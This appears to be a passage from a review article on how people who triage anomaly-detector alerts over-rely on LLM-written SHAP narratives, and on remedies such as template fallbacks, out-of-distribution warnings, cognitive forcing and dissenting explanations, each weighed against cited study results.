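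The formula applies when each arm has its own cases. Using the same cases in every arm, with different reviewers, cancels out differences in difficulty and so needs fewer judgements. The test still needs a variety of cases, because one narrative may be far more misleading than the next, and fifty people's reactions to one are little guide to the others. The LLM judges gave 240 verdicts on corrupted forecasts with narratives, but these covered only 60 weeks, so Lukassen and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each week its own level of difficulty.

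Judgements by the same reviewer also resemble each other. If every reviewer works in all four arms, in shuffled order and with different alerts in each, personal habits largely cancel out when the arms are compared. But a reviewer who has spotted a placebo may read the real narratives more warily.

### Falling back on a fixed template

No published trial appears to have tested the measures below as remedies on narratives written from attributions. Lukassen and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that systems producing such narratives had yet to adopt forced reflection or dissenting explanations, which researchers had developed for other kinds of explanation. The evidence therefore comes from similar tasks.

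The simplest measure is to replace a narrative that fails its automatic checks with a template that a program fills in. For the invented alert, the filled template could read: "Score 0.65, base value 0.10. Raised by: data sent, 4.2 GB (+0.35); login at 03:00 (+0.25). Lowered by: failed logins, 6 (−0.05)." If the sign convention is right, this text can't contain a sign error or an invented motive.

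Klymenko's system for industrial sensors has such a fallback, but he didn't test whether operators decide better with it. For SHAP narratives, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' method of comparing the narrative with the attribution table could trigger the fallback. This is cheap, since writing and grading a narrative with GPT-4o cost *Explingo*'s developers about 0.38 cents in 2024. The comparison can't catch reasons that the language model added from general knowledge, because the table contains nothing to check them against.

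How often the template appears depends on the language model. If the model makes as many sign errors as GPT-4o mini, it makes more sense to use the template for every alert. With a good model, the template will appear mostly on alerts with surprising attributions, and a reviewer who finds it dull may skim those alerts.

A fallback also does nothing about narratives that are faithful to a bad table, such as one computed from corrupted inputs.

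### A warning outside the text

To catch corrupted inputs, Lukassen and colleagues suggest a separate check that compares each input with its range in the training data. They would show the result before the narrative, so that fluent prose can't obscure it. A range check would have caught all 60 corrupted weeks, but nobody has tested what readers do when such a warning and a reassuring narrative appear together.

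With many features, setting simple limits on each one produces too many warnings. Suppose the check flags any case with a feature value outside the middle 98% of the training data. With nine independent features, it would flag 17% of ordinary cases, and with 280, nearly all of them. To flag only one ordinary case in 100, each of the 280 limits could exclude only about one ordinary value in 28,000.

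Anomaly detectors raise an alert because a case is unlike the training data, so a warning that the case is unusual only repeats the alert. A useful warning has to concern the data rather than the behaviour it records, such as a physically impossible sensor reading, a missing feed, or a connection recorded as lasting 71 minutes in one field and 47 milliseconds in another.

Two lines of evidence suggest modest expectations for warnings. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, displayed an AI's confidence beside its explanation only when the AI was uncertain. People's decisions didn't differ significantly from those of people who saw the explanation alone. In mammography, software that marks suspicious areas reduces missed cancers when it marks the right place. When it fails to mark a cancer, readers miss more than they would without the software, according to *The message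 matters*. Reviewers could likewise check less carefully whenever a warning is absent.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) compared human decisions on familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks. Interactive explanations made the AI's help seem more useful but did little to improve performance. The study gives a reason to test explanations on both kinds of case, but it didn't test whether a warning would help.

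### Deciding before reading

Buçinca and colleagues mainly studied *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Its explanations listed the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. The researchers meant these explanations to be comparable to SHAP output, but did not use an attribution method to produce them.

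In one forcing design, people answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's answer. In another, they had to click to see it, and in a third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
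| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss of accuracy on right ones. The paper doesn't report that loss, but a rough calculation puts it at a fall from about 72% to 67%. Where fewer than one in four outputs are wrong, the loss weighs more heavily against the improvement.

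The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. This difference appeared for the complete answer, including the replacement, but both groups gained about equally on the ingredient alone.

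Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse. In the skin study, physicians who diagnosed first deferred less to the classifier. Everyone in the Delft loan study also decided first, but those who then read GPT-4's account of SHAP and other explanations still gave up most of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

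A reviewer of alerts can't judge a case entirely independently, because its presence in the queue shows that the detector flagged it. An interface can still withhold the score and the narrative until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. This would probably lose most of the time that the score saves, which was 28 seconds per decision for Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts, but the organisation would learn how often reviewers abandon their own answer for the detector's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. It measures reliance better than agreement does, since people can agree with a detector without relying on it.

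Making an answer easier to check may work better than requiring people to think harder about it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task. For an alert, that would mean linking each claim in the narrative to the log entry it is based on.

### An argument for the other side

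*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) came closest to testing a remedy on real attributions. The researchers asked 178 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a classifier, and highlighted the words that LIME identified as behind each prediction. One group also saw another model's opposite prediction, with the words behind it highlighted.

People who had a second model agreed with wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the words supporting the prediction. Another group saw the first model's evidence both for and against its prediction, and relied on wrong predictions significantly more than the group with a second model. So including negative attributions in a narrative based on SHAP values may do less to prevent overreliance than adding a second model that disagrees.

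Overall accuracy didn't fall significantly, which Reingold and colleagues take as a sign that people hadn't simply become more sceptical of everything. This was a weak test, because the classifier was right about only 12 of the 20 reviews. If people had agreed with it 15 percentage points less often on both the correct and the incorrect outputs, their accuracy would have dropped by only 3 points. In a queue where 95% of outputs are right, the same change would lower accuracy by 13.5 points.

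The researchers had also chosen only reviews on which the two models disagreed. In practice, two models often make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to show. Reingold and colleagues' second models corrected between 28% and 40% of the first model's errors. Training a model to disagree more often didn't necessarily help. With one method, disagreements rose from about 28 to 53 of the 320 test reviews, but errors corrected went from about 15 to 14.

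Retraining a model until its prediction flips can produce a dissenting model for almost any single case, and a language model could write a counter-argument even more easily. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) argues for using language models as devil's advocates in this way. But if the original model is right in 19 of 20 cases, 19 of 20 counter-arguments will support the wrong answer, and reviewers may soon learn to skip them.

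One way to limit the harm is to show counter-arguments only when a user's trust in the AI is high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared showing them always, never, or only when trust was above 8 out of 10. Showing them only at high trust reduced overreliance and raised accuracy in almost all the settings tested. An alert system that did the same would have to keep estimating how much each analyst trusts it, either by interrupting them with questions or by inferring trust from how often they agree with it.
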